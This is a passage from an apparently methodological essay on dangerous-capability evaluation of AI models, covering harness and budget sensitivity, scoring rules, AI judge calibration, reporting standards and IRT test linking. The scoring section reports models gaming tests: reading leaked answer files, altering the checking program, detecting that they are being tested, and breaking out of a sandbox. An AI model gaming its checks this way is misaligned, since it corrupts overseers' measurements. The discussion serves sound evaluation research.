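ARC-AGI-3 is an unusual test, and memory matters a great deal in a long game, but *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) examined ordinary multiple-choice tests. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered the same 3,679 questions from four public tests under 26 configurations, which differed in the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. To score an answer, the evaluator either read what the model wrote or took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Each configuration was one that honest evaluators use, and everything else stayed the same.

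One model, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration. Four of the twelve models came first in at least one configuration, although two of them each did so in only one, by three questions or fewer. Relabelling the options with digits instead of letters moved first place from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b, whatever order the options were in.

The scoring method made the most difference. On average, a model got 60% of the questions right under every order of the options and 40% under every prompt format, but only 31% under every scoring method. Yet test protocols usually fix the order of the options and let each evaluator choose the scoring method.

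Parupudi also calls a question "config-fragile" for a model if the model gets it right under some configurations and wrong under others. On average, such questions account for 95.7% of the gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because guessing can make a question look fragile. If a model guesses independently among four options each time, it has less than one chance in a thousand of being wrong under all 26 configurations. Questions a model can't answer will therefore tend to look fragile, and almost any gap between two models will seem to depend on them. The swings in total score don't have this weakness.

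The study covers only four-option questions and models of up to 70 billion parameters, so its figures may not carry over to frontier models doing long tasks. However, Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka (2025) similarly concluded in *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* that hidden implementation choices account for much of the variation in model rankings.

Tests of agents, which work through many steps with tools, may be less sensitive to some of these choices. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise run by government institutes from several countries. In one part, evaluators gave two open models 119 hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect. Raising the temperature lowered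 one model's success rate but did not affect the other's. This may be because the two models had different limits on how unlikely a word they could pick.

Evaluators can't tell in advance which settings will matter for a new model, so they should vary a few on a small sample of tasks before the main test. If changing a setting moves the score by more than the guard band, they should fix its value in writing.

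### Plotting the score against the budget

The gain of up to 59% on the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack hadn't levelled off at the largest budget tested. OpenAI recommends describing a result like this as performance under that harness and budget, rather than as the most the model can do. A curve of score against budget gives readers more information.

Suppose Model A scores 50% with 10 million tokens and 52% with 100 million, while Model B scores 45% and then 70%. If the threshold is 60%, a test at 10 million tokens puts both models below it and makes A look like the greater concern. A curve of score against token budget shows that A has levelled off and that B crosses the threshold somewhere between the two budgets. The curve also lets evaluators with unequal funds compare their results at a budget they both tested.

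The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes curves of this kind. It plots the steps completed in the attack against the tokens used, with one line for each model and a shaded band from its worst run to its best. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A vertical line at 10 million tokens marks where the number of runs drops, so the part of the curve that matters most for a threshold has the least data.

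Raising the token limit helps much more in some tests than in others. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model with a limit of 115,000 output tokens succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts to build a simulation, because it used up its tokens before writing anything. With twice the limit, it succeeded in 32 of 62. In the joint exercise, by contrast, one model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder exercises, but doubling the limit barely helped because the model had been using tokens without making progress. Hitting the limit is therefore weak evidence that the limit caused the failure, and the evaluator has to raise it to find out.

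More spending doesn't always go with better results across models either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares agents that attack systems with agents that investigate attacks. Success in the attack exercises rose with spending, but in the investigations Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while costing less and using fewer tokens than some other models.

Evaluators can plot the whole curve from one set of runs. They run each task once with a large budget, then count a success at a smaller budget only if the model had finished within that smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* treats this as the most credible method because it compares a run with itself. Seah and colleagues used it for limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens.

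The method assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have behaved the same way up to the cutoff. That may be false if the agent can see how much of its budget is left, as it can in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026). It is somewhat reassuring that in one batch of the power electronics study, all four attempts succeeded even though the instructions still gave the old limit and the real one had doubled. Four attempts are too few to settle the matter, so it's worth checking the curve against some runs that are actually stopped early.

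### Counting tokens, money and attempts

"Ten million tokens" can mean different amounts of work, depending on how tokens are counted. An agent rereads its own history at every step, and providers cache that text so that the model can reuse it with less computation. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts cached tokens in full. *Agent in a Bottle* counts a cached token as a tenth of a new input token and an output token as two new input tokens. A run with 100 million cached tokens, 5 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens comes to 106 million by the simple count and 17 million by the weighted one.

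*When Agents Slow Down* argues that, on a logarithmic scale, the choice moves a curve sideways without changing its shape. That is good enough for studying how agents improve with more tokens. But a threshold with a budget is checked at a fixed point on the horizontal axis, so the shift can change whether an agent meets it.

Dollar limits also have problems, because prices change and some spending has little to do with ability. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 on development and the other 97.5% of the money on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved the app. A $500 limit could have stopped it while it was waiting for approval.

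A written limit also has to match what the evaluator did. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, yet every Astra result in the table above cost more. The published costs may cover more than one run, or the foundation may have made an exception, but a reader who wanted to repeat the test would have to ask the foundation which it was.

When an attacker can keep trying, the average cost per success may be more informative than the success rate. A model that succeeds 20% of the time at $1,000 an attempt costs an average of $5,000 per success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at $200 an attempt costs $4,000 per success, so it is cheaper for the attacker despite its lower success rate. OpenAI recommends reporting cost per success where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts. This figure is less informative when a failed attempt would alert the victim or when the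 attacker can't tell which attempt worked.

### Deciding what counts as a success

A model can pass a task without showing the ability the evaluator wanted to test, for example by finding a file that contains the answer or altering the program that checks its work. Evaluators call this reward hacking, and how they treat it can change the result more than most improvements in the model would. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's figure was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The same runs would therefore have fallen below or above a threshold of 40 hours, one working week, depending on the counting rule.

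A simpler example shows why the figures can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. If cheating counts as failure, the score is 40%. If the evaluator leaves out the 30 cheated tasks, the score is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, the score is 70%. Models probably cheat more on tasks they can't otherwise solve, so leaving out the cheated tasks would make the test easier and the score too high.

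For a danger threshold, the evaluator should ask whether a model's shortcut would work for a real attacker. Reading an answer that the evaluator left accessible wouldn't help outside the test, so it should count as a failure. Breaking out of the test environment to steal a password may be the ability that a cyber threshold describes. In that case, the evaluator should report it as evidence of danger even if it isn't a proper solution to the task.

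Evaluators need to write such rules before they see the results. The instructions in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks for testing hacking, require the agent to reach each machine by a legitimate attack. Markers it places by tampering with the software that runs the simulation don't count. No list of rules will cover every trick, so human reviewers still have to read a sample of the successful runs. When they find cheating, the report should give the score under each way of counting those runs.

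The scoring rules also need to cover refusals. If a model declines 15 of 100 questions about weapons, counting the refusals as wrong answers lowers its score by up to 15 points, although someone who got past the safeguards might get all 15 answered. Broken tasks also lower scores, since no model can solve a task that lacks a necessary file. Leaked answers and models that detect they are being tested distort scores too, and these distortions are harder to correct by changing the scoring rule.

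Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on whether the scoring gives partial credit. Mythos Preview completed the whole network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. It would therefore cross a threshold set at half the steps but not one set at completing half the attempts. Evaluators should choose between these measures based on the threshold's description. If the harm requires a complete attack, the completion rate is the better basis for the verdict, and average progress is an early warning.

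### Calibrating human graders and AI judges

Answers such as laboratory protocols or long records of an agent's actions need a grader, and some graders are stricter than others. Evaluators increasingly use AI models as judges because experts are slow and expensive. In another part of the joint exercise, two AI judges and human annotators assessed whether agents had behaved safely on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

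The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, when agents started on a harmful request and then paused to ask the user a question, the humans failed them for partly complying, while some judges passed them because they hadn't finished. In Mandarin Chinese, though, both judges were stricter than the humans. The humans also handled unclear cases inconsistently, with some annotators forcing a pass or fail and others marking the case as not assessable.

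Evaluators start calibration with a shared set of answers, perhaps 200, that come from several models and cover the range of quality, with plenty of borderline cases. Experts grade the answers independently, without seeing the AI judge's grades, then settle their disagreements and write down the reasons. Every new grader, human or AI, grades the same set before working on real results.

Simple agreement is a misleading way to compare the grades. Suppose the experts pass 40 of the 200 answers. A judge that failed every answer would agree with them 80% of the time and be useless. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

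$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes an answer. The useless judge gets a kappa of zero. A better judge might pass 60 answers, including 35 of the 40 that the experts passed. It would then agree with the experts on 170 answers, or 85%. Chance alone would produce 62% agreement, so kappa would be $(0.85 - 0.62)/(1 - 0.62)$, or about 0.61. That is well below the 0.80 that *Measurement Without Validity* proposes for a related measure. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle more than two graders and missing grades.

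Evaluators should first calculate how closely the experts agree with each other. If the experts' agreement is only 0.6, the grading instructions are probably too vague, and it makes little sense to require 0.8 from the AI judge.

Kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. The judge in the example passed 25 answers that the experts failed and failed only 5 that they passed, so it would report 30% where they would report 20%. An evaluator can use the shared set to correct for this. Let $s$ be the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passes (35 of 40, or 87.5%) and $f$ the share of their fails that it passes (25 of 160, or 15.6%). Then

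$$\text{estimated expert score} = \frac{\text{judge's score} - f}{s - f}$$

If the judge gives a new model 35%, the formula estimates that the experts would have given it about 27%. With a cut score of 30% based on expert grades, the correction moves the model from above the cut score to below it. The estimate is rough because $s$ comes from only 40 answers. It also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes with the new model as with the old ones, which may not hold if the new model is better at making wrong answers sound right. Each generation's answers should therefore go into the shared set.

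*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, lists kappa, alpha and Spearman correlation as suitable measures of agreement. Spearman correlation isn't enough by itself for a threshold, because it measures only whether two graders put the answers in the same order. A judge that gave every answer ten points more than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them and could still push a model over the threshold. The standard also cites evidence that AI judges recognise answers from their own model family and score them more generously, so an evaluator who compares companies should check the judge separately on each company's models.

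With many graders, a statistical model can estimate how strict each one is. The many-facet Rasch model, which Mike Linacre introduced in 1989, extends the item response theory formula:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m - b_i - s_j$$

The chance $P$ that grader $j$ passes model $m$'s answer to task $i$ rises with the model's ability $\theta_m$ and falls with the task's difficulty $b_i$ and the grader's severity $s_j$. If an average grader would pass an answer half the time, a grader with a severity of 0.4 would pass it 40% of the time, and one with a severity of −0.4 would pass it 60% of the time. If the strict grader marked all of last year's answers and the lenient one marked all of this year's, the pass rate could rise by as much as 20 points even if the models were identical.

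The model can separate severity from ability only if several graders score some of the same answers. It also assumes that each grader is equally strict with everything. The judges that were lenient in most languages but harsh in Mandarin Chinese break that assumption, so the model would need an extra term for each combination of judge and language.

The evaluator should rerun the shared set whenever the judge changes, whether through a new version of the judging model or an edit to its instructions. In the joint exercise, the first instructions described only ways to fail, and the organisers had to rewrite them because some successful outcomes still triggered a failure. If the old judge passed 60 of the 200 shared answers and the new one passes 44, scores may fall by about eight percentage points even if no model has changed. The evaluator can then regrade the previous generation's saved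 answers with the new judge, so that the same judge grades both generations.

### The record another evaluator needs

STREAM sets out what a developer should publish about each chemical or biological test. McCaslin and colleagues drafted it with feedback from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and most have a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. The table below draws on STREAM and adds details that matter for agents and for thresholds.

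| What to record | Detail | Place in STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, safeguards active, whether it matches the released model | Minimum |
| Harness | Prompts, tools and scaffolding, with software versions | Outline is the minimum; detail for full credit |
| Budget | Limits on tokens and time | Full credit |
| Token counting | How cached tokens count; share of runs that hit the limit | No separate criterion |
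| Sampling | Temperature and similar settings | Full credit |
| Tasks | Number used; how the evaluator chose them from a longer test | Number is the minimum; choice for full credit |
| Scoring | Answer format and success rule | Format is the minimum; success rule for full credit |
| Cheating | How the evaluator looked for it and counted it | No separate criterion |
| Human graders | Qualifications, instructions and agreement | Minimum; agreement statistic for full credit |
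| AI judge | Model, instructions and check against experts | Minimum; agreement statistic for full credit |
| Results | Summary score with its uncertainty | Minimum |
| Repeats | Number of runs | Full credit |
| Other conditions | Results with other tools, safeguards or harnesses, or a statement that there are none | Minimum |
| Cut score | Which scores would show that the ability is present or absent, and whether the evaluator fixed them beforehand | Full credit |

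The standard requires several details that determine whether two results are comparable, such as the token limit and the temperature, only for full credit. A report could therefore meet every minimum requirement and still omit what another evaluator needs to repeat the test. The standard also rates only the reporting, so a badly designed test with a thorough write-up would score well.

A model's name isn't enough to identify it, because developers can update a model without renaming it. For example, Mythos Preview's two results on the simulated network attack came from different versions of the model. The difference between the results could be due to chance, but AISI found that the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. *AgentCyberRange* lists the agent software version, the model and the company serving it for each combination tested, which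 is more than most reports do, but it gives a dated model version only for GPT-5.5.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as the questions in a weapons test or the method for getting past a safeguard. STREAM lets a developer leave them out of its report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms in the report that it has seen them. The same party could hold the shared set of graded answers.

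McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not make a test repeatable, because the model version, the harness or the tasks may be private. Evaluators should therefore keep every answer, the full log of every run and the results for each task. If the developer later withdraws the model, other evaluators can no longer test it, but they can still regrade its saved answers and logs.

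## Carrying a threshold from an old test to a new one

Even an evaluator with perfect records eventually has to replace a test. Saturation or contamination may make the old test useless, or researchers may add harder tasks, as METR did when it revised its suite. The evaluator then has to convert the old cut score into one for the new test.

Rerunning a single old model, as the evaluator did in the invented case, gives only a rough answer. People who run school and licensing exams face the same problem whenever they write a new exam, and have developed methods that make better use of the results.

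### Shared tasks and shared models

Two tests need something in common before anyone can link them. In a shared-tasks design, the new test includes some tasks from the old one, called anchors, and different models can take each test. Suppose last year's models scored an average of 50% on the old test and this year's models scored the same on the new one. If last year's models solved 40% of the anchors and this year's solved 60%, the new models are better and the rest of the new test must be harder.

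In a shared-models design, the same models take both tests, and the tests need not have any tasks in common. Examiners are wary of doing this with people, who get tired and learn from the first test. A frozen model keeps nothing from the first test, provided the evaluator clears any notes it saved. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this design on five public benchmarks. It split the questions into blocks of at least 100, fitted each block separately, and aligned the blocks using thousands of models that had answered every question. Far fewer models will have taken both generations of a test for dangerous capabilities.

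The choice between shared tasks and frozen reference models often depends on what is still available. If developers have withdrawn last year's models but the evaluator kept the result for each task, only shared tasks will work. If the old tasks have leaked, the evaluator can still use frozen models trained before the leak, because their results on the old test are unaffected. An evaluator who can use both methods should, because a large disagreement between them suggests a problem with the shared tasks or the reference models.

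### A scale without a fixed zero

The simplest model for linking is the one Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published in 1960. It uses the same formula as the Bookmark method:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the prediction. A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 1, and a model with an ability of 12 has the same chance with a task of difficulty 11. The results therefore can't show where zero should be. The software has to set it, commonly at the average ability of the models in the data.

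If this year's models are better on average, that choice moves the zero up, and a task that hasn't changed gets a lower difficulty. Two scales fitted separately will then differ by a constant, apart from estimation error. The evaluator can estimate that constant by averaging the difference in difficulty over the anchors, a method called mean linking.

Richer models allow some tasks to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model gives each task a discrimination $a$ as well as a difficulty $b$:

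$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is ability. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every $a$ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the software must also choose a unit, often the standard deviation of the models' abilities. If this year's models are more varied than last year's, the unit gets larger. The conversion then needs a stretch $A$ as well as a shift $B$:

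$$\text{old} = A \times \text{new} + B$$

In the mean-sigma method, $A$ is the standard deviation of the anchors' old difficulties divided by the standard deviation of their new ones, and $B$ is the old mean minus $A$ times the new mean. The ratio is easy to invert by mistake. A quick check is to convert the anchors' new difficulties and confirm that their mean and standard deviation match those of the old ones.

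A three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of success from guessing, which might be about 25% on a question with four options. The conversion leaves this minimum unchanged because it is a probability, which doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit.

### One threshold with two cut scores

Suppose the old test has four tasks and the threshold is an ability of 1.5 on its scale. The evaluator runs this year's models on the four old tasks, which serve as anchors, and on five new ones, then fits a new Rasch scale.

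| Anchor task | Old difficulty | New difficulty | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The average difference is 0.6, so old = new + 0.6, and the threshold of 1.5 on the old scale becomes 0.9 on the new one.

To turn this into a cut score, the evaluator calculates the expected score on each test for a model exactly at the threshold. On the four old tasks, its chances of success are 92%, 82%, 62% and 38%, which average 69%. The five new tasks have difficulties of −0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.9 on the new scale. The same model's chances on them are 73%, 62%, 50%, 38% and 27%, which average 50%. The cut score is therefore 69% on the old test and 50% on the new one, although the threshold hasn't moved. Examiners call this true-score equating, which treats two scores as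 equivalent if they are the expected scores at the same ability.

Keeping the cut at 69% would make the threshold much more lenient, because a model expected to score 69% on the new test would be expected to score about 82% on the old one. Converting the difficulties but leaving the threshold at 1.5 is a less obvious mistake. It would put the new cut at 63%, which is also too high.

The same conversion at other abilities shows why subtracting a fixed number of points doesn't work.

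| Ability, old scale | Ability, new scale | Old test | New test | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 50% | 29% | 21 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 69% | 50% | 19 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 83% | 71% | 12 |
| 4.0 | 3.4 | 95% | 91% | 4 |

The gap between scores on the two tests shrinks near the top because scores can't exceed 100%. If the evaluator had used one strong reference model, seen its score drop from 95% to 91%, and lowered the threshold by the same four points, the new threshold would have been 65% instead of 50%.

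Allowing for a stretch makes little difference here. The anchors' old difficulties are about 4% more spread out than their new ones, so the mean-sigma method would put the threshold at 0.86 and the cut at 49%. The difference would be larger for a threshold far from the anchors' average difficulty, so evaluators should choose some anchors that are easier than the threshold and some that are harder.

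Real anchors won't agree as closely as these four. If $n$ models take each test and there are $k$ anchors, the shift has a standard error of at least about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{nk}}$$

With ten models on each test and four anchors, the formula gives 0.45, which would move the new cut score by about 10 points. Using twenty anchors would reduce the shift to between four and five points, and using twenty anchors and 100 models would reduce it to between one and two. The formula assumes that the models' results are independent, and it leaves out errors from a statistical model that fits badly. An evaluator should add the uncertainty of the link to the guard band, because the 50% cut is an estimate.

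### Three ways to join the scales

Mean linking compares two scales that the evaluator has fitted separately. The evaluator can instead fit all the old and new results together (joint re-estimation, or concurrent calibration), or hold the anchors at their old difficulties while fitting everything else (fixed-parameter calibration).

| Method | What stays the same | What can move | Records needed |
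|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linking | Every value on the old scale, including the threshold | The shift between the two scales | Both sets of anchor difficulties |
| Joint re-estimation | Only the rule that sets the zero and the unit | Every difficulty and ability, including those of past models | Every model's result on every task, old and new |
| Fixed-parameter calibration | The anchors' difficulties, and with them the old scale and the threshold | The new tasks' difficulties and the new models' abilities | The anchors' old difficulties and the new results |

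Joint re-estimation uses all the evidence, so it can correct an old difficulty estimate that was wrong because few models had attempted the task. But it can also change a past model's estimated ability even though nobody has retested the model. If a re-estimation raises every value by 0.2 and the threshold stays at 1.5, a model that had been at 1.4 moves to 1.6 and is now above the threshold. The evaluator has to move the threshold too, which is easier if the policy defines it by something outside the scale, such as the ability expected to score 69% on the four old tasks.

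Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, and earlier models' scores move slightly when Epoch AI re-estimates the index. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes it as fixed at 150 for GPT-5 and calibrated on about 165 models. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 142.7 in a later table. That change is small compared with the 7.9-point difference *Frontier Lag* gives between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, but it would have moved o1 from below a threshold of 142.5 to above it, although the model was the same. A threshold at 150 would be steadier because it would mean "as capable as GPT-5". However, fixing one model's score sets only the position of the scale, so a threshold far from 150 could still move if the size of a point changed.

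Fixed-parameter calibration avoids this problem, and it suits a rule that people have to apply for years. But it also preserves mistakes in the old estimates. If those estimates rated the anchors 0.3 too hard, every later model that does well on them will be rated 0.3 too able. As a compromise, an evaluator can use fixed values for verdicts and run a joint re-estimation every year or so as a check. If the two differ by more than the guard band, the evaluator can correct the scale and announce the change, so that past verdicts don't change unnoticed.

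No method of joining scales can separate the effect of a new test from the effect of a new harness if both change at once. If this year's models attempt the anchor tasks with a better harness, they will solve more of them, and the evaluator will attribute the improvement to the models. One solution is to treat each combination of model and harness as a separate test taker, so that last year's model with this year's harness has its own ability. This works if the new harness helps about equally with every task. If it adds a web browser that helps with only a few tasks, those tasks change difficulty relative to the rest and make poor anchors.

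The simpler solution is to keep the harness fixed while linking the old test to the new one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, combined item response theory with fixed scaffolds when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Costa reports that CAISI also controlled token budgets, used tasks it had kept private, and reported the full cost of each result. The evaluator needs the fixed harness only to work out where the old threshold falls on the new test. After that, it can test the new model with the strongest harness available and place the result on the same scale.

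### Evidence from exams and benchmarks

In the largest comparison of linking methods, *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, Benton and Carroll (2025) tried 69 equating techniques on 1,000 real school exams from Cambridge's exam boards, each with at least 5,000 candidates. They split each exam into two shorter forms that shared some questions, and used all the candidates' results to establish which scores on the two forms were equivalent. They then applied each technique to the results of only 50 to 2,000 candidates per form and measured how far its conversion was from the true one. They also varied the share of questions the forms had in common, from 18% to 40% of each form, and the difference in ability between the groups taking them.

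Most of the techniques performed about equally well, although the best one depended on the situation. Other techniques consistently beat identity equating, which assumes that the same percentage means the same thing on both forms. A developer who keeps a 60% cut score after changing the test makes this assumption. With 100 candidates or fewer per form, the best performers were Rasch equating and odds-transform equating. Benton and Carroll developed the odds-transform technique for the study. It matches zero, full marks and the average score on one form with zero, full marks and the average score on the other. They suggest Rasch equating, ideally with joint estimation, as a good default.

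These findings apply only partly to AI. The two forms came from the same exam, so they tested largely the same knowledge, whereas a revised AI test may add whole new kinds of task. In the most extreme condition, the groups differed by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and two generations of AI models could easily differ by more. Ranking techniques at 50 candidates also doesn't show that 50 candidates are enough.

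In *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026) used simulated test takers with known abilities to check how well a link recovered the right values. Samples below 100 gave inadequate results. They fitted the two- and three-parameter models, which need more data than the Rasch model, so the minimum for a Rasch link may be lower. More anchors helped, with diminishing returns. Links were also better when test takers couldn't guess the answers and when the anchors sharply separated strong test takers from weak ones. They cite a 1988 comparison by Hills and colleagues in which ten anchors worked well and five didn't, which is another reason not to rely on four.

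The closest test with AI models is *Growing Pains* (April 2026), by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues. They used results from 395 models on six public datasets and from 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They started with one dataset and added the others one at a time, choosing anchor questions from each and locking those questions' values before adding the next. A new model then had to answer only the anchor questions, and the method predicted its score on the full dataset.

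With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were wrong by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points. Errors didn't build up as the chain of datasets grew, and joint re-estimation was no more accurate, though it took more work at every step. This is good evidence that locking the anchors loses little accuracy. But if the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 2.5 points means that about one prediction in twenty will be wrong by more than six points, which would use up most of an eight-point guard band.

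Choosing the anchors by how sharply they separated models made the predictions much worse, which seems to contradict Weber and colleagues. The predictions were probably worse because the sharpest questions were bunched in one part of the scale. Habba and colleagues got better predictions by grouping similar questions and taking a representative from each group, which spread the anchors across easy and hard questions. An evaluator who is carrying over a single threshold might still want extra anchors near it, as long as others are well above and below it.

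*Growing Pains* simulates the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order, so it doesn't show whether anchors chosen with today's models will work for models that solve problems differently. Li and colleagues tested this more directly by holding out newer models and whole model families, and concluded that the questions' estimated properties transferred reasonably well. Both studies used public datasets of mostly short questions. An evaluator with 30 long hacking tasks can't pick 100 representative anchors, and may have only a handful of models that have attempted all 30 tasks.

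### How many models a link needs

Habba and colleagues found that 25 reference models were enough on MMLU, but that the six-dataset collection needed about 100 for stable results. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have far fewer reference models. In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Costa examined the link between METR's old and new task suites, which relies on seven models measured on both. Costa compared the logarithms of the time horizons METR reports for the two suites. A slope of 1 between them would mean that a constant multiplier converts old horizons into new ones.

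The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If one model's horizon were twice another's on the old suite, it would be about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. If the suites agreed exactly at one hour, an eight-hour threshold on the old suite would correspond to about 12 hours on the new one, with a range of 8.4 to 18 hours across the slope's confidence interval. A developer that kept the threshold at eight hours would unintentionally be applying a stricter rule.

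Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact, although they are uncertain too. Error in the old horizons usually flattens the fitted line, so it probably doesn't explain a slope above 1. Dropping any one of the seven models left the slope between 1.126 and 1.275. The result is reasonable evidence of some stretch but poor evidence of how much. Costa estimates that seven models can reliably reveal a departure from a slope of 1 only if it is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take 31 models, or 23 in a comparison between MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Both estimates assume that the extra models would be as noisy and as spread out as the existing ones. Choosing both weak and strong models would reduce the number needed.

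Whether a link has a stretch also depends on the scale used for the scores. For six models that had taken both MMLU tests, Costa got a slope of 1.31 using plain percentages, 1.98 using their logarithms and 0.98 using log-odds, the scale the Rasch model uses. On plain percentages, the new test appears to exaggerate differences between models, while on log-odds a simple shift appears to be enough. The 95% interval for the log-odds slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16, so a shift is a workable assumption, but six models provide only a weak test of it.

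Reference models from the same developer share training data and tend to fail on the same tasks, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Suppose 30 reference models come from five developers, six from each, and the errors of models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5. They would provide about as much information for estimating a shift as nine unrelated models. Open-weight models from many developers are therefore useful even if they are well behind the frontier, provided they can solve some of the tasks.

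In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined small and unusual sets of models in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The standard estimation methods from human testing could become impossible to run on very large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size, but they sometimes gave unreliable rankings and task difficulties when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Both conditions are likely with frontier models, since a few strong ones often sit well above a cluster of weaker ones. An evaluator can test for this problem by simulating results for the planned number of models, with a known threshold, and checking how often the link between the old and new tests places the threshold correctly.

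Another remedy is to fit the model with a built-in assumption that extreme values are unlikely. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks using up to 192 AI models. To check whether the estimates were stable, they split the AI models into two halves, picked the 25 questions that separated models most sharply in one half, and measured how sharply the same questions separated models in the other. On one benchmark, the questions kept only 28% of their apparent sharpness without this assumption and 68% with it.

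The Rasch model's simplicity is an advantage when few AI models have been tested, even though its assumption that every task separates models equally sharply is often wrong. Rivera and colleagues rejected that assumption on all eight benchmarks. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this assumption reduces accuracy. It used 189 models and more than 31,000 multiple-choice questions to predict held-out results. The Rasch model predicted 80.9% of them correctly, the two-parameter model 81.6% and a four-parameter model 82.3%. On a stricter measure that also scores the predicted probabilities, the two-parameter model's error was about 12% lower than the Rasch model's. That measure matters for linking because a cut score is an average of predicted probabilities. The two-parameter model is probably worth using with hundreds of models, but not with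 seven.

The Rasch model also makes verdicts easier to explain. If two AI models attempt the same tasks and solve the same number, the Rasch model gives them the same ability, so the threshold corresponds to a number of tasks solved. Under the richer statistical models, as Jo and Wilson point out, two AI models with the same accuracy can get different abilities depending on which tasks they failed, so two that each solved half of a test could be on opposite sides of a threshold. That may be the better verdict if the tasks differ in how much they reveal about ability, but the developer of the restricted model will reasonably want to know why its model was restricted and the other was not.

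### When one number covers several skills

All these methods assume that a single ability explains how models do on both tests, but a model that knows a lot of biology may be bad at working out why an experiment failed. If the new test measures a different mix of skills, the link between old and new scores depends on which models the evaluator used to make it.

Suppose half of an old biology test covers knowledge and half covers troubleshooting. Model X scores 90% on the knowledge tasks and 50% on the troubleshooting tasks, while Model Y scores 60% and 80%, so both get 70% overall. The new test is one-fifth knowledge and four-fifths troubleshooting, and tasks of each kind are as hard as before. X now scores 58% and Y scores 76%. If the old threshold was 70%, using X's scores to match the two tests would put the new threshold at 58%, while using Y's would put it at 76%. Adding more models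 like X would make the 58% threshold look more certain, but it would not make that threshold more correct.

For example, Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation in models' estimated abilities across the eight safety benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Those benchmarks mostly measure how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, and a model that refuses more of those may also refuse more harmless ones. Capabilities are probably more closely related, since scores on capability benchmarks tend to rise together. But Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) note in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that benchmarks meant to measure similar skills can rank models in contradictory ways. They propose giving every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it, because they think some models are better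 prepared than others for a given test. If preparation explains much of the disagreement, the skills may be more closely related than the rankings suggest.

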